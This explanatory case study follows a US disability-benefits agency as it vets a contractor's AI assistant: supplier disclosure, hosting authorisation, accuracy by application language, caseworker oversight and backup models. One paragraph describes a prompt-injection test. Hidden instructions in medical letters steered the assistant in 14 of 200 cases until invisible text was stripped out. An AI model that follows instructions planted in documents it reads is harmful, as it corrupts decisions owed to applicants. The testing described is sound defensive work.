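Suppose a US agency that pays disability benefits receives 5,000 applications a week. A contractor offers an AI assistant that reads each application and its medical letters, extracts the relevant facts and recommends a decision. The contractor built the assistant on another company's hosted model. The agency classifies the assistant as high-impact because the facts it extracts will influence each decision, even if a caseworker makes that decision.

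The contractor supplies the model developer's use policy and model card. It must also disclose its own additions, a set of standing instructions and a search index of benefit rules. The developer won't explain how it checked its training data for poisoning, and the agency has no contract with the developer. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes OMB's warning that the information available through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB memo imposes detailed new disclosure requirement on government contractors* (2025) advises contractors to write the same disclosure duties into their own contracts with developers. The agency records the refusal and asks the contractor to add these duties at its next renewal.

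The agency then finds that the contractor's FedRAMP authorisation covers its application but not the service that hosts the model. It postpones testing until the contractor has moved the model to an authorised service, because results from the old service might not apply to the new one.

**Accuracy.** Testers run 3,000 past applications whose outcomes specialists have rechecked. The assistant recommends the right decision in 95% of them. Of the 1,800 applicants who were entitled to benefits, it would have refused 54:

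| Language of application | Entitled applicants | Wrongly refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 27 | 1.8% |
| Spanish | 300 | 27 | 9.0% |
| Total | 1,800 | 54 | 3.0% |

With 300 cases, the true error rate for Spanish applications could be anywhere from 6% to 13%, and even 6% is unacceptable. The testers send the same documents straight to the base model, and most of the errors disappear. The fault is in the contractor's code, which cuts off long documents after translating them. After the contractor fixes it, the assistant wrongly refuses six of 300 new Spanish applications (2%).

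An applicant could hide an instruction to recommend approval in a medical letter that the assistant reads. The testers put harmless versions of such instructions in 200 letters, and the assistant follows 14 of them. The contractor then changes its software to remove text that isn't visible on the page. In a second test with 200 new letters, the assistant follows none of the instructions, though the true rate at which it follows them could still be as high as 1.5%. The assistant's account can read applications but can't approve a payment.

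The agency puts 25 wrong refusal recommendations in a trial queue, and caseworkers catch only 15. It therefore hides the recommendation and has caseworkers decide from the extracted facts, each linked to the page it came from. If a caseworker's decision differs from the hidden recommendation, a second caseworker reviews the application. In a new trial, caseworkers decide 23 of 25 similar cases correctly. Refusal letters give the caseworker's reasons and explain how to appeal. The agency keeps the model version and extracted facts with each case so that whoever hears an appeal can examine them.

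**Loss of supply.** Staff receive 5,000 applications a week and can process 5,600 with the assistant. In a drill without it, they processed only 3,800 a week, so the backlog would grow by 1,200 a week. The contractor says switching to another developer's model would take three weeks. By then, 3,600 applications would be waiting. With the assistant's replacement in place, staff could reduce the backlog by 600 a week, so clearing it would take another six weeks.

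The agency won't accept this, because some applicants have no other income. It requires the contractor to keep a second model ready that passes the same tests, and to be able to switch to it within one week. That limits the backlog to 1,200, which staff could clear in two weeks. The second model gets 93% of the recommendations right, and the agency accepts it for temporary use. The agency also tests a small open-weight model on its own machines. This model extracts facts well but makes poor recommendations, so the agency keeps it for extraction only, in case an order removes both hosted models on the same day.
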